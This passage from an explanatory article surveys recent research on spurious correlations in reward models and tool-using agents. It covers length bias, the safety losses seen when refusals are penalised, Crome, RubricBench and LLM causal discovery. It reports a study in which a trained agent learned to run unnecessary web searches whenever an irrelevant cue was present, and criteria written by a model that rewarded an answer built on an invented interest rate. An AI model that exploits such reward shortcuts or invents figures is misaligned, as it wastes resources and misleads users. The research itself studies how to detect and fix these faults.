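| Reasoning | 66.18% | 71.56% | 82.88% | 89.87% |
| Overall | 72.46% | 74.54% | 83.22% | 86.83% |

Safety got worse in both cases. When a prompt asks for something harmful, the right answer is often a refusal, which does not do what the prompt asked. Lu and colleagues limited the decline by switching off the error term for about 7 per cent of the training pairs, those in which the chosen answer looked especially off topic. They could do this only because they knew that following the prompt is sometimes wrong.

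The assumption that length is unrelated to the prompt is also doubtful, since a request for an essay calls for more words than a request for a date. In a sample of 100 answers, though, the error had almost no correlation with length. The assumption seems riskier for flattery, because an answer that repeats a user's mistaken opinion may make the prompt very easy to recover.

### Asking a language model which qualities matter

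A third source of causal knowledge is another language model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome, in which a language model names the qualities that should determine the reward, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher.

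Such rewrites don't separate thoroughness from length, because a more thorough version is usually longer. The mathematical argument for Crome doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that no causal feature affects a spurious one. In practice, Crome also takes pairs of answers, matches each pair with an unrelated question, and labels the pair a tie. For example, a long and a short explanation of photosynthesis are equally useless to someone asking about tax. A reward model that gives credit for length alone will score the long one higher, so training on the tie discourages this bias without anyone having to list it.

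With one base model, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2 to 87.8 per cent. Accuracy on safety rose from 77.5 to 87.1 per cent, whereas Lu and colleagues' method had lowered it. Crome also did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of edit that keep an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing.

General qualities such as accuracy are easy to name, but *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that it is harder to say what a particular prompt requires. The study asked language models to pick the better answer in 1,147 pairs, using no criteria, criteria the model had written itself, or criteria people had written after seeing only the prompt.

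| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written criteria require the assistant to ask for the rate. The model-written criteria check the arithmetic, so they favour an answer that uses a made-up rate of 3 per cent. Having a model write more sets of criteria didn't help, as GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0 per cent with 4 sets and 46.8 per cent with 32.

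These figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. But these are the cases where a reward model most needs outside knowledge. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that different language models write considerably different criteria, so the choice of model affects which qualities count.

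Learning the criteria from human choices can close the gap. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced the gap from 24.1 to 0.3 points on the same benchmark by looking for criteria that separate preferred answers from close alternatives. But this brings back the original difficulty, because if length sways people's choices, criteria learned from those choices may reward length too.

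### How well language models know causes

Tests on causal graphs show more directly how far to trust a language model's causal knowledge. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (Patel, Patel et al., 2026) tested six models on Asia, a well-known graph of eight variables that include smoking, lung diseases and breathlessness. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was almost perfect. Most of the models proposed too many arrows, and several of the weaker ones drew one directly from smoking to breathlessness, although the graph links the two only through disease. Scores also depended on how the researchers described the variables. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.29 out of 1 when it saw only the variables' names and 0.84 when the descriptions included causal hints.

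A language model's high score on the Asia graph may reflect memorization. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that a small model, gpt-5-nano, could reproduce that graph almost perfectly but had memorized little or nothing of the other graphs tested. To avoid this problem, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, collected graphs that researchers had published after the language models' training data ended. One method of questioning a language model scored 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease. Combining the model's answers with observational data raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. Some of the remaining errors may not be due to the model, because the five experts who produced the Alzheimer's graph often disagreed.

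A language model and a statistical method can each correct some of the other's errors, so combining them seems sensible. In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) keep the arrows on which both agree and score the disputed ones using both kinds of evidence. This generally gave more accurate graphs than either alone. But *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) warns that once a language model's output has influenced a graph, it is hard to tell whether an arrow came from the data, the model's training text, the wording of the prompt or an invented explanation.

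Better causal knowledge would not settle whether a reward model should favor long answers, because that depends on what the user needs and what the developer is trying to build. Even if the developer learned from a language model that length sways raters, they would still have to decide whether the chatbot should be brief.

### Agents that search for the wrong reason

The same kind of error can affect how a model goes about a task, as well as what it writes. Developers often train agents, which are language models that can use tools, by rewarding correct final answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code is useful. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a label that looked like a web index reference number. The type of question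 therefore determined both whether the cue was present and whether searching would help.

They then gave the agent maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often it searched the web, which these problems don't require.

| Cue | Hard maths: with cue, without | School maths: with cue, without |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6%, 2.7% | 40.1%, 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5%, 1.8% | 21.3%, 1.2% |
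| Instruction to mark the final answer | 23.4%, 1.7% | 9.5%, 0.0% |

A developer who checked only final answers could easily miss the extra searches. Because the agent could ignore the search results, it solved almost as many of the school maths problems with the web-index label (83.0 per cent) as without it (84.4 per cent).

When the researchers instead put code-related cues on the maths problems, the agent did not start running much unnecessary code on factual questions. They attribute this to how well the agent had learned each task. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, while its maths accuracy hardly changed. The cue's meaning also mattered, since code-related cues on the factual questions raised unnecessary searching by at most 3.5 points. The learning explanation is plausible, but it rests on one comparison between two very different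 tasks, with one small model and one training run per condition.

The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. When the cue was an instruction to mark the final answer, it raised searching on hard maths problems by 11.7 points if 80 per cent of the training questions that carried it were factual. There was no increase at 70 per cent. The researchers don't know whether other cues or longer training would have a similar threshold.

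To fix this, they had GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The effect of the cues on searching then fell to 0.3 points or less, with no general loss of accuracy in maths. The causal knowledge again comes from a language model, but judging whether an algebra problem requires a web search is much easier than judging what makes an answer good.

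An agent that stores past experience can carry a mistaken association from one task to the next. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of a household agent whose memories of heating food mention a microwave. The agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved memory mentions one, even though the task should determine where it goes. In one test with such household tasks, adding a memory system raised a model's accuracy from 51.9 to 76.3 per cent. But it also raised the rate at which the model relied on correlations attributed to a hidden common cause, from 7.3 to 61.8 per cent. Correlations got that label when the researchers' graph showed neither a causal path between the two variables nor a recorded common cause. An arrow missing from the graph could produce the same pattern, so some of these correlations may be causal.
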